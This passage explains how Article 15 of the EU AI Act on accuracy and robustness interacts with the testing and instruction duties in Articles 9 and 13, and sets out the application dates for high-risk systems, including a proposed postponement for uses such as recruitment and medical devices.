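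Article 15 sets no numerical standard, so a developer might try to satisfy it with good average performance. Other parts of the Act make that harder. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect performance. Article 9 requires testing before release, and earlier in development where appropriate, against measures and thresholds the developer has set in advance. A company that waited until the last week before release to test could still comply with the timing rule, but it would have little time to fix any problems it found.

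These requirements mostly don't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety rules. For other high-risk systems, the Act as passed in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The date that applies to a given product is in the amended text of the Act. A team choosing sensors for a new medical device in late 2026 may well still be selling it when Article 15 takes effect, even if that isn't until August 2028.
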